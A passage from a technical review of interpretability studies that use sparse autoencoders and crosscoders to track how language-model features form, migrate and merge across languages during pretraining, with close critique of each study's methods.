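| Inaba and colleagues, first version | LLM-jp, 1.8 billion parameters | 6 | TopK, 32,768 latents, 32 active | None |
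| Sawmya and colleagues | Pythia-12B | 25 | TopK, 512 latents, 1 active | One fixed SAE |
| Stecher and colleagues | Pythia-160M and 410M | 7 | TopK, 49,152 or 65,536 latents, 32 active | One-to-one matching by activations |
| Järve and colleagues | A small vision transformer | Up to one per epoch | BatchTopK, 960 latents, 32 active on average | Best match or fixed SAE |

### From single tokens to concepts

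Xu and colleagues sorted latents into two kinds by reading the inputs that activate them most. Token-level latents fire mainly on one token, such as "century", while concept-level latents fire on several related tokens. For example, a concept-level latent for user authentication fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()".

Token-level latents existed at checkpoint 0, before any training, when most other latents looked like noise. Concept-level latents were taking shape by steps 5,000 to 11,000, and both kinds were stable by the end of training. In a sample of 256 latents, some kept their token throughout (maintaining), some moved from one meaning to another (shifting), and some went from noise to a coherent meaning (grouping). A latent for the word "firm" first responded to both "hold firm" and "landscape design firm", but by the end it responded only to companies.

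The early token-level latents may be weak evidence of learning. Every occurrence of "century" enters the network as the same vector, and later layers add to that vector without erasing it. An SAE can therefore find a direction for the word even in a network with random weights. The shifting pattern is also doubtful, because a warm-started latent keeps its index even if it comes to represent an unrelated feature. Xu and colleagues warn that tracking every initial latent consistently isn't feasible, partly because early activations merge and some checkpoints are far apart.

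Inaba and colleagues found a similar order in a different model. They labelled the first 100 latents by hand at each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240. Uninterpretable latents declined steadily. Token-level latents became more common until the middle of training, and concept-level latents increased after that. Unlike in the results of Xu's group, token-level latents weren't common at the start, when latents mostly fired on random fragments. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, since Inaba's group examined layer 12 of 24 and the main results of Xu's group come from layer 4 of 24. A random network mixes more of the surrounding text into each token's representation by layer 12 than by layer 4.

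Inglis also reports that simple features appeared before complex ones in Pythia-70M. This fits the distributional simplicity bias hypothesis that networks learn the simplest statistics of their data first. The study was a four-week course project on one very small model, so it adds only a little evidence for the hypothesis.

### Measuring how a feature forms

Reading examples can't settle whether a feature forms gradually or suddenly, so Xu and colleagues devised a progress measure. They take the 25 inputs that most strongly activate latent $i$ at the final checkpoint. They then run those same inputs through an earlier checkpoint $t$ and compare the resulting activations, $\mathcal{A}_i^t$:

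$$M_i(t) = \overline{\text{Sim}}(\mathcal{A}_i^t) - \overline{\text{Sim}}(\mathcal{A}_{\text{random}})$$

Here $\overline{\text{Sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs in a set, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{random}}$ is the set of activations of unrelated inputs. If the 25 inputs have an average similarity of 0.7 and random inputs have 0.2, the measure is 0.5. A value near zero means that the network's activations for the 25 inputs aren't yet much more similar to each other than those for unrelated inputs.

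The measure was high from the start for token-level latents, but for concept-level latents it usually started low, rose and then levelled off. Most curves were smooth, which the researchers take as evidence that features form gradually. They found similar trends when they compared SAE latents instead of raw activations, and when they studied Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and two sizes of GPT-2.

Repeated tokens can inflate the measure. Xu and colleagues give the example of a latent with 10 inputs ending in "-ing" and 15 ending in "-ed". Of the 300 possible pairs, 45 + 105 = 150 have the same ending. If those pairs start with a similarity of 1, and the other pairs and the random baseline are at 0, the measure starts at 0.5 even though the network has not yet connected the two endings.

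Averaging can also make sudden changes look smooth. Suppose each of 25 inputs joins the group abruptly, but at a different time. The measure would still rise gradually. When 13 inputs have joined, for example, 78 of the 300 pairs are similar, so the measure is about a quarter of the way up.

The most serious limitation is that the inputs are chosen at the final checkpoint. A feature that formed at step 5,000 and vanished by step 50,000 has no latent at the end, so it has no curve. The choice also favours rising curves, because the 25 inputs were selected for belonging together at the end. Choosing inputs at several checkpoints would show whether other features rise and then fall.

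In one model, a GPT-2 small replica, all activations became almost parallel early in training. The baseline similarity between random inputs was then near 1, which forced the measure close to zero for every latent. The researchers call this feature collapse and advise tracking features only after that point.

To check whether warm starting had created the pattern, Xu and colleagues reversed the order of training, starting with the SAE for the last checkpoint and training it further on successively earlier checkpoints. The progress curves kept the same overall shape, which is evidence against the concern that early latents fill the dictionary and leave no room for later features. This concern mostly doesn't apply to the version of the measure based on raw activations, since that version uses the SAE only to choose the 25 inputs.

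### Meaning settles before direction

In the warm-started series, Xu and colleagues also compared each latent's decoder direction over training with its final direction. The similarities were mostly low at first, rose quickly in the middle of training and levelled off at high values late on. Many directions kept changing after the latent's meaning, as judged by its top examples, had settled.

Further SAE training could change a latent's direction even if the network didn't change. Reversing the series doesn't rule this out, because the SAE would still drift away from its final state. But the similarities levelled off late in training even though the researchers kept training an SAE on each new checkpoint, so this drift is probably small.

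Stecher and colleagues found the same separation with independently trained SAEs. They studied the roughly 50 long-lived latents in each model, which they call carriers. By step 1,000, the carriers fired in much the same pattern as at the end of training, but their directions were close to random relative to their final ones.

They then put each carrier's step-1,000 direction into the final SAE. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the carriers did. Neither study shows whether features moved separately or the whole activation space rotated, moving every feature together.

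### Separate languages before shared meanings

Bilingual models allow a more specific test of abstraction, because a concept that two languages share can't depend on one token. Inaba and colleagues studied LLM-jp models trained on about 950 billion tokens of English and 592 billion of Japanese. They trained SAEs on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in each language. They called a latent English or Japanese if more than 90% of its strong activations came from that language, and mixed otherwise.

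In the middle layer of the largest model, with 3.7 billion parameters, most latents were mixed during the first 400 million tokens. The share of mixed latents then fell sharply until about 4 billion tokens, as latents specialised in one language, and rose again after that.

The two mixed periods are quite different. The test text is half English and half Japanese, so a latent that fires at random also counts as mixed. To tell noise from shared meaning, the researchers measured how varied a latent's tokens are and how varied their meanings are:

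$$R_i = 1 - \frac{H_{\text{semantic}}(i)}{H_{\text{token}}(i)}$$

$H_{\text{token}}$ is the entropy of the tokens that activate latent $i$. $H_{\text{semantic}}$ is the entropy after grouping tokens with similar meanings. If "dog" accounts for 50% of a latent's activations, "cat" for 40% and "hat" for 10%, the token entropy is 0.41 (using base-10 logarithms). Grouping "dog" and "cat" gives shares of 90% and 10%, with an entropy of 0.14, so $R$ is 0.66. A latent that fires on unrelated words scores near 0.

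Scores were low in the first mixed period and high in the second. One late latent fired on "assign", "assigned" and the Japanese word for "assign". So the model seems to have learned meanings within each language first and connected them across languages later.

A latent that fires on only one token automatically scores 1, so a high average late in training could come partly from single-token latents, even if the mixed latents were less coherent. The examples suggest otherwise, but there are only a few. Splitting is another possible explanation, since an SAE of fixed size may represent "assign" with one latent per language at one checkpoint and a single latent at another, depending on how similar the two directions are. Because the researchers didn't link latents across checkpoints, they can't tell whether shared latents grew out of English and Japanese ones or formed separately.

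To test whether the shared latents matter, they took the fully trained model's activations, kept only the contribution of 5,000 latents of one kind, and added a tenth of that contribution to the same layer of a checkpoint at step 10,000. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better.

| Added to the step-10,000 model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.70 | 25.78 |
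| English latents | 18.53 | 25.64 |
| Japanese latents | 18.65 | 25.33 |
| Mixed latents | 18.36 | 25.20 |

Mixed latents helped both English and Japanese more than the latents specific to each language did. This is good evidence that mixed latents contain something useful that the younger model lacked. It's weaker evidence that they were useful because the languages share them. The groups had equal numbers of latents, but mixed latents may fire more often and so bring in more of the finished model.

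### School subjects and the final dictionary

Sawmya and colleagues studied when a model learns subjects such as physics and law. They ran 26,074 questions from two academic tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, through Pythia-12B and saved the activation of each question's last token. They trained a small SAE on the final checkpoint and had a language model label its latents. They kept only the latents whose labels predicted their activity on ten test questions with at most one false positive.

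Fewer than 3% of these latents were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 32 points, rose by 56 between steps 30,000 and 40,000, and ended above 99%.

The endpoint was almost certain in advance, since the dictionary came from the last checkpoint. The early values are also hard to interpret. This SAE activates exactly one latent on every question at every checkpoint, so the percentage seems to reflect how many different latents activate across all the questions. If early activations all point in similar directions, only a few latents will ever activate, regardless of what the model has learned. The researchers suggest that the dip may reflect a reorganisation of the model's representations, but a change in direction that the final dictionary couldn't capture would produce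 the same dip.

Physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy had some active latents from the first steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business had none until about step 10,000. Sawmya and colleagues link the early activity to how often numerical, symbolic and formal language appears in the training text.

A simpler explanation is that the early subjects had more latents. The researchers assigned latents to subjects by comparing the wording of labels, which gave each early subject 12 to 29 latents and each late one 3 to 7. If every latent had a 3% chance of being active early, at least one would be active in 59% of groups of 29 but in only 9% of groups of 3. The labels also match the subjects only loosely. The three history latents are labeled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions", so their timing is weak evidence of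 when the model learned history.

### Births and deaths

Of the six studies, only the one by Stecher and colleagues centres on latents that appear and disappear. They compared checkpoints at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, in four layers of each model. Between neighbouring checkpoints, they paired latents one to one to maximise total correlation, then rejected pairs that correlated below 0.5. They counted unpaired latents as births or deaths.

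The table gives their counts in thousands. They count every token on which a newborn or dying latent fires, so broad latents weigh more.

| | Steps 0 to 1,000 | Steps 1,000 to 10,000 | Steps 10,000 to 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of checkpoints compared | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Births, Pythia-160M | 1,288 | 154 | 91 |
| Deaths, Pythia-160M | 225 | 77 | 366 |
| Births, Pythia-410M | 1,414 | 287 | 82 |
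| Deaths, Pythia-410M | 306 | 115 | 136 |

The reported slowdown of roughly fortyfold is in the rate per step, which depends heavily on the spacing of the checkpoints. From the first interval to the second, the number of births fell about eightfold in Pythia-160M and fivefold in Pythia-410M, and the number of deaths fell less than threefold. The rest of the slowdown comes from the length of the second interval, which is 9,000 steps instead of 1,000. If matching errors produced the same number of false births in every comparison, the rate of false births per step would still fall ninefold. Comparisons across long intervals also miss latents that appear and disappear between two checkpoints. Births did become much rarer, but the size of the slowdown is uncertain.

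The SAEs were each trained on only 256,000 activations at most, while Xu and colleagues used 300 million tokens for the first SAE in their series. Undertrained dictionaries are likely to differ more by chance, which adds false births and deaths. However, the researchers repeated the work with a larger training budget and with new random starting points. The number of carriers varied by no more than 12% between starting points.

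The many late deaths in Pythia-160M come from the last layer studied, where the SAE stopped working. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of live latents in that layer fell from 612 to 39, while the model's loss kept improving. The layer itself did change. Its largest activation values shrank about sevenfold, and its activations came to occupy far fewer dimensions. But the model is unlikely to have lost hundreds of features while getting better at prediction. The SAE's reconstructions had become so poor that they did more harm than replacing the layer's output with its mean. Ten times as much SAE training produced 38 live latents instead of 37, so undertraining wasn't the cause.

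### Whether early survivors matter more

By step 1,000, 37 of the 51 eventual carriers in Pythia-160M and 29 of the 49 in Pythia-410M were present. Pythia-160M's loss was still above 5 nats at that step, and it eventually fell to about 2.9. About a third of the carriers were already weakly active in the untrained network.

Carriers appear early partly because of how they are defined. A carrier must be stable at four of the six later checkpoints, so it can't first appear after step 40,000. Stecher and colleagues point out that the pattern gets stronger under stricter definitions, with the share of carriers present by step 1,000 rising from 73% to 86% and then 100%. But the strictest definition requires a latent to be present at all six checkpoints, including step 1,000, so the share has to be 100%.

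Broad latents survived far more often than narrow ones. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. Matching may exaggerate this gap, because the narrowest latents that count as alive fire on only about 100 of the 20,000 test tokens. A slight drop in activity is enough for such a latent to count as dead, and its correlations are computed from few examples.

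Removing all the carriers at once did more damage than removing a comparison group, which suggests that carriers are important. The difference was clear in Pythia-410M and less clear in Pythia-160M. Removing latents one at a time showed no such difference between broad and narrow ones. The researchers matched the comparison group to the carriers by number, layer and breadth of reach, but not by how often the latents fire, so removing the carriers may have done more damage just because they fire more often.

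Of the 51 Pythia-160M carriers, a language model could label 32 with at least medium confidence. Removing those 32 raised the loss by 0.001 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats, about as much as removing all 51, though the uncertainty is very wide (0.06 to 2.55). Many of those 19 respond to broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and HTML separators. In this model, then, the early and stable latents that matter seem to handle the mechanics of text encoding, while removing the ones for discourse and word endings had almost no effect.

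Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict carriers from firing patterns at step 1,000. Given one future carrier and one other latent, their predictor ranked the carrier higher about four times in five. Because carriers are rare, only 4 of the 37 latents it ranked highest in Pythia-160M became carriers, though this is still nine times the rate expected by chance. The most predictive property was how broadly a latent fires, and firing broadly also makes a latent easier to match.

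By the end of training, 64% of live latents in Pythia-160M and 53% in Pythia-410M either fired mostly where a carrier also fired or were linked to a carrier through a chain of latents that overlapped in this way. The researchers interpret this to mean that carriers seed later features. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and a latent that fires very widely will overlap with many narrow ones whether or not it helped them form.

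### Features that move between layers

All these studies follow features over time within a single layer. Järve and colleagues also compared features across layers. They trained ViT-Tiny, an image classifier with 12 layers, for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet and on a smaller dataset with broader classes. They then trained SAEs on the vector that summarises the whole image at each layer. For each latent, they mapped how strongly its activity correlated with that of its best counterpart at each point, with epochs along one axis and layers along the other.

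They say that a feature migrates when the layer where it is easiest to detect changes. To measure this, they ignore layers where the similarity $S_\ell$ is less than half the feature's best score away from its starting point, and average the positions of the rest:

$$m = \sum_\ell \ell\,P_\ell, \qquad P_\ell = \frac{e^{S_\ell}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Suppose a feature scores 0.8 in layer 5 and 0.6 in layer 4 early in training, so its center is 4.55. If it later scores 0.8 in layer 2 and 0.6 in layer 3, its center is 2.45, and it has moved 2.1 layers toward the input. A feature counts as migrating if it moves more than one layer and isn't spread widely across layers.

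Most migration happened early in training and went toward earlier layers. At most 4% of features moved deeper from any starting point. Where movement was strongest, features shifted an average of about 2.5 layers toward the input. Features in deeper layers settled first and stayed in place more reliably, while those in early layers often lasted a long time without settling in one layer.

Some of this movement may be features spreading to more layers. If a feature starts in layer 8 and later becomes equally detectable in layers 6 and 7, its center moves to layer 7 even though it is still detectable in layer 8. Spreading has little effect on the count of migrating features, but the average shift includes features that spread. Features in the last layer can also move only toward the input, and those in the first layer only away from it. Järve and colleagues used one training run per dataset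 and stopped SAE training before it fully converged. They say that stronger claims would need several runs.

The latents also became more specific during training. The share that responded mainly to one class of image rose from 8% at epoch 1 to 33% at epoch 300. The study found no link between what a latent represents and how it migrates.

Language models also differ between layers, though none of these studies tracked individual language features from layer to layer during training. Inaba and colleagues found shared Japanese-English latents mainly in the middle layers. Upper layers had latents for longer phrases, such as Japanese street addresses. In the lowest layers, single latents fired on unrelated tokens, such as "on" and the Japanese word for Antarctica. The researchers point out that those layers have to distinguish about 100,000 tokens, while the SAE had only 32,768 latents, so this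 may be due to the dictionary's limited size.

They also found more shared latents in larger models, with a gradual increase between 150 million and 3.7 billion parameters. Sawmya and colleagues report a much more abrupt effect. They rotated the activations of smaller Pythia models to fit those of the 12B model as closely as possible, then applied the 12B model's dictionary. Fewer than 5% of its labelled latents were active in Pythia-160M, compared with about 95% in Pythia-410M. But the rotated activations also begin to match the 12B model's local geometry much better at 410M, so the jump may show where the dictionary starts to fit rather than where models gain the concepts.

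### Agreement between the designs and the role of matching errors

Errors in matching latents across checkpoints can't explain why latents go from noise to single tokens or one language, and then to concepts and shared meanings. Inaba and colleagues compare only the proportions of different kinds of latents at each checkpoint, and the activation-based progress measure of Xu and colleagues compares inputs instead of matching latents. Both studies still have weaknesses. The coherence score that Inaba and colleagues use for their Japanese-English latents automatically gives 1 to any latent that fires on a single token. Xu and colleagues labelled latents by hand and took their examples from the final checkpoint.

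The studies also roughly agree on when the first change happens. Stecher and colleagues place most of the turnover in Pythia before step 1,000, which is about 2 billion tokens into training. In the Japanese-English model, latents became coherent between 400 million and 4 billion tokens.

The studies disagree about how much happens afterwards. Stecher and colleagues suggest that the first 1% of training largely fixes the set of important features and that the rest mostly adjusts their directions. But concept-level latents in Pythia-410M were still forming after step 5,000, and shared Japanese-English latents were still increasing long after 4 billion tokens. The results probably differ because Stecher's group set the cutoff for counting a latent as alive at one token in 200. A latent for "assign" in two languages would fire far less often, so they would have excluded it. Their claim may hold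 for very common features but not for most concepts.

The same cutoff helps explain why the two studies have seemingly contradictory findings about breadth. Xu's group saw narrow latents first and broader ones later, while Stecher's group saw broad latents first and narrower ones forming beneath them. Most single-word latents are too rare to appear in Stecher's study.

Of all the results, births, deaths and lifetimes depend most on matching. Missed matches make features look short-lived, while the combined score that Järve and colleagues use can make them look too persistent. A simple control would be to train two SAEs on the same checkpoint and match their latents with the usual rule. If 30% of latents had no match in this control, a 30% birth rate between two checkpoints would not be evidence that the network had changed.

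## Pretraining studies with one shared dictionary

Crosscoders avoid the errors that come from matching latents between separate dictionaries, because each latent keeps the same index at every checkpoint. Two groups have used them to study pretraining. Ge and colleagues described how the whole dictionary changed across 32 checkpoints from a single training run. Bayazit and colleagues compared two or three checkpoints at a time in three models and focused on the latents that affect grammar.

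### Features present at the start and features that form later

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. They used all 20 of Pythia's public checkpoints from before step 10,000 and 12 from the remaining 133,000 steps. Although the crosscoders used one set of latents for all checkpoints, they reconstructed each checkpoint's activations about as well, and as sparsely, as SAEs trained on that checkpoint alone.

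The latents' decoder norms follow two main patterns over training. Initialization features already have a substantial norm in the untrained network. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover and then slowly decline. Emergent features have almost no norm until about step 1,000 and peak at widely varying times after that. Some rise abruptly and others gradually.

Initialization features aren't evidence of learning, because SAEs also find latents in untrained networks. Initialization features make up most of the dictionary in Pythia-160M's first two layers, which mainly handle single tokens. Their number depends on which checkpoints the crosscoder includes. In *Learning to Read Out*, a crosscoder trained on readout weights lost nearly all its early-decaying features when the researchers left out the first checkpoints.

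The overall pattern was the same in two more Pythia-160M runs with different random seeds, on a different text collection, and with 16 checkpoints instead of 32. Features also emerged around step 1,000 in a GPT-2 model from Stanford. Ge and colleagues couldn't test OLMo or BLOOM, because neither has public checkpoints early enough to show the transition.

### The turn around step 1,000

Features also seem to change direction at about the time the emergent ones appear. Ge and colleagues compared the decoder vectors of emergent features between every pair of checkpoints. On average, a feature's vectors from before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to its later ones. After that step the directions rotated slowly, and the final directions still resembled those from just after it.

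Part of this rotation is probably noise. Emergent features have almost no decoder norm before step 1,000, so their early directions are close to random and would look perpendicular to later ones even without any real rotation. But some of the rotation is likely real, since the long-lived latents of Stecher and colleagues also changed direction after step 1,000 while firing in much the same pattern.

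The cause of the turn is unclear. The turn happens during warm-up, the first 1,430 steps of Pythia's training, when the learning rate rises. Ge and colleagues analyzed existing training runs, so they couldn't test whether a different learning-rate schedule would change when it happens. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) excludes the warm-up from its analysis of Pythia.

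### Lifetimes and features that change latents

Ge and colleagues measured a feature's persistence by counting the checkpoints at which its norm was above 30% of its largest value. Most emergent features passed this threshold at more than 60% of checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) are at that step or later.

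The number of checkpoints where a feature appears doesn't measure how long it lasts, though, because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. A feature present from step 1,000 to step 9,000 would count at nine checkpoints, while one present from step 47,000 to the end would count at only eight, despite lasting twelve times as long.

A crosscoder can also divide one long-lived feature among several latents. Ge and colleagues found three latents in Pythia-160M that all fired on long passages of repeated text. Each appeared abruptly, lasted for a separate stretch of training, and ended abruptly. They searched for similar directions in dictionaries of different sizes and found almost exactly one such latent at each checkpoint after step 2,000, but the total number over training grew with the size of the dictionary.

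From decoder norms alone, one would conclude that several features formed and vanished here, but the network represented repeated text throughout. The researchers suspect that the features' firing patterns shifted slightly during training, which a single crosscoder latent can't represent. Evidence that a feature formed abruptly is therefore stronger if no similar latent disappears at the same time.

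The opposite error, in which one latent combines unrelated features, is probably uncommon, since the latents reportedly had consistent interpretations. But someone reading only the examples that activate a latent most strongly could miss a weaker second meaning.

### Whether decoder norms measure feature strength

All these histories depend on the assumption that a larger decoder norm means a stronger feature. To check this, Ge and colleagues used a smaller crosscoder with 6,144 latents. For each latent and checkpoint, they trained a linear probe to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the latent fires. If the norm measures strength, the probe should make smaller errors where the norm is larger.

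The correlation between norm and probe error averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153 across latents. This is good evidence that norms track a typical latent's rises and falls, though the fit is much weaker for some latents. It doesn't justify comparing the norms of two latents, because each correlation uses only one latent's history.

The check isn't fully independent of the crosscoder, because the crosscoder uses activations from all checkpoints at once to compute whether a latent fires. If a latent's value comes mainly from late checkpoints, late activations will predict it better for that reason alone.

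In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch of this kind in crosscoders that cover eight layers of one model. They measured how evenly each latent depended on the layers, on a scale from 1 (a single layer) to 8 (all layers equally). The average was above 7 when judged by decoder norms, but only about 2 when they set one layer's activations to zero at a time and measured the change in the latent's value. Researchers could run the same test on checkpoints to find which ones a latent depends on.

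### Simple features before complex ones

Ge and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features, based on each feature's strongest examples. The scale ran from 1, for a feature for a single word, to 5, for one that unites diverse contexts under a theme. Features with higher ratings tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.309.

A correlation of this size accounts for about 10% of the variation, so complexity is a poor guide to when a particular feature will peak. The peak can also come long after the feature first appears. With 100 features, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.48.

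The order was clearer for features identified with fixed rules in Pythia-6.9B. Previous-token features, which respond to the preceding token, arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features fire on the second "A" in "A B … A B" but not on the first. Most induction features arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that fire repeatedly within specific contexts. Induction heads depend on heads that copy information from the previous token, so previous-token features should come first.

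The late appearance of induction features is more surprising. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads had formed by about 5 billion tokens, whereas Pythia reaches step 10,000 after about 20 billion. The models differ, so the comparison is rough. The late features may refine an ability the model already had. Earlier versions of that ability may also have had their own latents, since the three latents for repeated text in Pythia-160M contributed to induction too.

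### Which latents matter for subject-verb agreement

To connect features with behavior, Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which a phrase separates the subject from its verb. They scored the model by how much it preferred the correct verb to the wrong one. Removing each latent separately at each checkpoint would take over 3 million ablations per sentence, so they estimated the effects from gradients:

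$$\text{attr}_i = \big[z_i(x) - z_i(\tilde{x})\big]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $x$ is the original sentence, $\tilde{x}$ is the same sentence with the subject switched between singular and plural, and $m$ is the score. If a plural-noun latent has a value of 3 on "teachers" and 0 on "teacher", and the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of the latent, its attribution is 1.5.

This estimate can be badly wrong because a gradient describes only small changes. For example, a score might rise equally with a latent's value until the value reaches 1, then stay flat. If the latent's value is 2, its gradient and attribution are both zero, although removing it would lower the score by 1. Both groups reduce this error with integrated gradients, which average the gradient at ten evenly spaced points between the latent's original and changed values. Here, the gradient is 1 at five of the ten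 points, so the estimate is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct.

In Pythia-160M, latents for plural nouns became important first, followed by latents that recognize the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase. Several of these latents took turns as the largest contributor, so the model kept changing how it solved the task.

The researchers then ranked latents by their average attribution over all checkpoints and ablated them. Removing a few tens of the top latents disrupted agreement, and keeping only a few tens of them was enough to recover it. Random sets of latents had far less effect. Ablation is stronger evidence than attribution because it measures the effect of removing the latents.

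Their claim that a small set of latents is both necessary and sufficient doesn't hold for every task. One exception is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top latents greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those latents didn't restore it. The researchers suggest that the task also needs features that don't distinguish between the two names.

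### A statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase

The loss falls rapidly before most emergent features appear. Ge and colleagues propose that during this time the model mainly learns how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow each other, then forms most of its features.

A model that uses only such statistics can't get its loss below a certain level. For example, suppose a language has four equally common words, and each word can be followed by only two others, with equal probability. A model that uses only the word frequencies can't get its loss below ln 4, or 1.39 nats. One that also uses the word pairs can reach ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

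In both Pythia models, the predictions quickly came to match the real frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and the loss approached the corresponding limits at about the same time. This timing suggests that the models had learned little else by then. The match alone wouldn't show this, because a fully trained model should also match these frequencies on average.

For the second phase, the researchers measured how much room the features take up in activation space. If $d_i$ is a latent's decoder vector at one checkpoint and $\hat{d}_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the feature's dimensionality is

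$$D_i = \frac{\|d_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{d}_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

A feature perpendicular to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and two features of equal strength in the same direction have 0.5 each. Three features of length 1 that lie 120 degrees apart in a plane each have 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.67. Their total is 2, the number of dimensions in the plane and the largest total possible. The total falls when features crowd together. If all three pointed the same way, each would have 0.33 and the total would be 1.

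In both models, the total fell and then rose around the time of the turn. In Pythia-160M it eventually reached about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues interpret this pattern as the network compressing its initialization features to make room for emergent ones. The final level was lower in Pythia-6.9B, probably because its crosscoder had only 8 latents per dimension, compared with 128 for Pythia-160M. Because the final level depends on the dictionary, the fall and rise within a single dictionary is better evidence for the two phases.

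Other research supports the statistical phase, at least in what models predict. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that word frequency, short word sequences and similarity of meaning account for much of the models' behavior during training, and that the pattern is consistent across three architectures. But two phases may be too few to describe the internal changes. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found three phases when they measured the geometry of activations in Pythia and OLMo for *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*.

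A model can also represent grammar before its predictions show it. *Learning to Read Out* tested this on Pythia-6.9B at step 512, using a linear probe on the last hidden state. The probe classified subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. There is therefore better evidence that the statistical phase describes the model's predictions than that it describes everything the model has learned.

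### From word endings to grammatical categories

Bayazit and colleagues studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters each. They selected checkpoints where the model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement changed sharply or its middle-layer activations shifted. For Pythia, these were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion.

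They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, and estimated each latent's indirect effect on the choice of verb:

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct}), \qquad \text{IE} = m_{\text{without latent}} - m_{\text{with latent}}$$

One of their test sentences begins "The octopi", where "have" is right and "has" is wrong. Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.30 and "has" a probability of 0.10 at 4 billion tokens, and removing a latent changes both to 0.20. Then $m$ rises from −1.10 to 0, so the indirect effect is 1.10.

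The table gives each checkpoint's share of a latent's total effect (its relative indirect effect) for some of the latents found in Pythia. The people who labeled the latents couldn't see these shares, so they couldn't fit their descriptions to the expected order.

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
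| "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns, mostly for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, agreement depended heavily on latents for particular words and word endings. Latents for broader grammatical categories became more important later. OLMo showed a similar change over a longer period. In both models, however, some of the latents that mattered mainly at the last checkpoint detected line breaks.

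Pythia's accuracy hardly changed after 4 billion tokens, but many of the 100 most influential latents mattered mainly at 4 billion or mainly at 286 billion. This suggests that the model kept reorganizing how it handled agreement. However, accuracy doesn't change if the model's preference for the right verb goes from 60% to 99%, so the model may still have been getting better at the task.

The crosscoder's L1 penalty could also exaggerate the reorganization. If the penalty shrinks a shared latent's decoder norm to zero at some checkpoint, the latent's indirect effect there is also zero. In OLMo, however, the raw activations kept changing between 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, after accuracy had mostly leveled off, and this evidence doesn't depend on the crosscoder.

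Some crosscoders were harder to train when the checkpoints were further apart. The OLMo crosscoder for checkpoints at 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens had an average of 425 dead latents, compared with none for 4 billion and 33 billion. But this pattern didn't hold for Pythia, which had nine dead latents both for the distant pair of 4 billion and 286 billion tokens and for the closer pair of 128 million and 1 billion.

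Reconstruction quality also varied between checkpoints. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from the crosscoder for three Pythia checkpoints raised the loss by 0.03 nats at 1 billion training tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The crosscoder therefore leaves out more of what the final model uses than of what the earlier ones use.

### Features that merge across languages

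BLOOM was trained on text in many languages, so Bayazit and colleagues could also look for features that become shared between languages. After 6 billion training tokens, many latents were active in only one language, such as one for the main verb in English sentences. Most of the latents that were already active in several languages responded to punctuation. Later in training, more latents for grammar and meaning were shared, including one for relative pronouns such as "that" in English and "que" in Spanish.

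The researchers took the ten latents with the largest effects on agreement in each of six languages and counted how many appeared on more than one list. Overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion training tokens, then rose clearly between 55 billion and 341 billion. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer latents with the other languages, and most of the ones Hindi shared were for punctuation or brackets.

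Several factors could explain this. Hindi verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, and both Hindi and Arabic use different scripts from the other four languages. Hindi also made up only about 2% of the training text, compared with 15% for French. Inaba and colleagues found many shared latents in a Japanese-English model trained on large amounts of both languages, so a different script alone doesn't prevent features from merging.

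It isn't clear that the late overlap in BLOOM represents shared grammar. Seven of the latents that matter mainly at 341 billion tokens appear in both the English and the French annotations. The annotators described two of them as detecting punctuation and brackets, and gave no description for the other five, which may still be involved in grammar. The Japanese-English results are better evidence that meanings merge across languages, because some of the shared latents there had clear meanings.

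### How strong the causal evidence is

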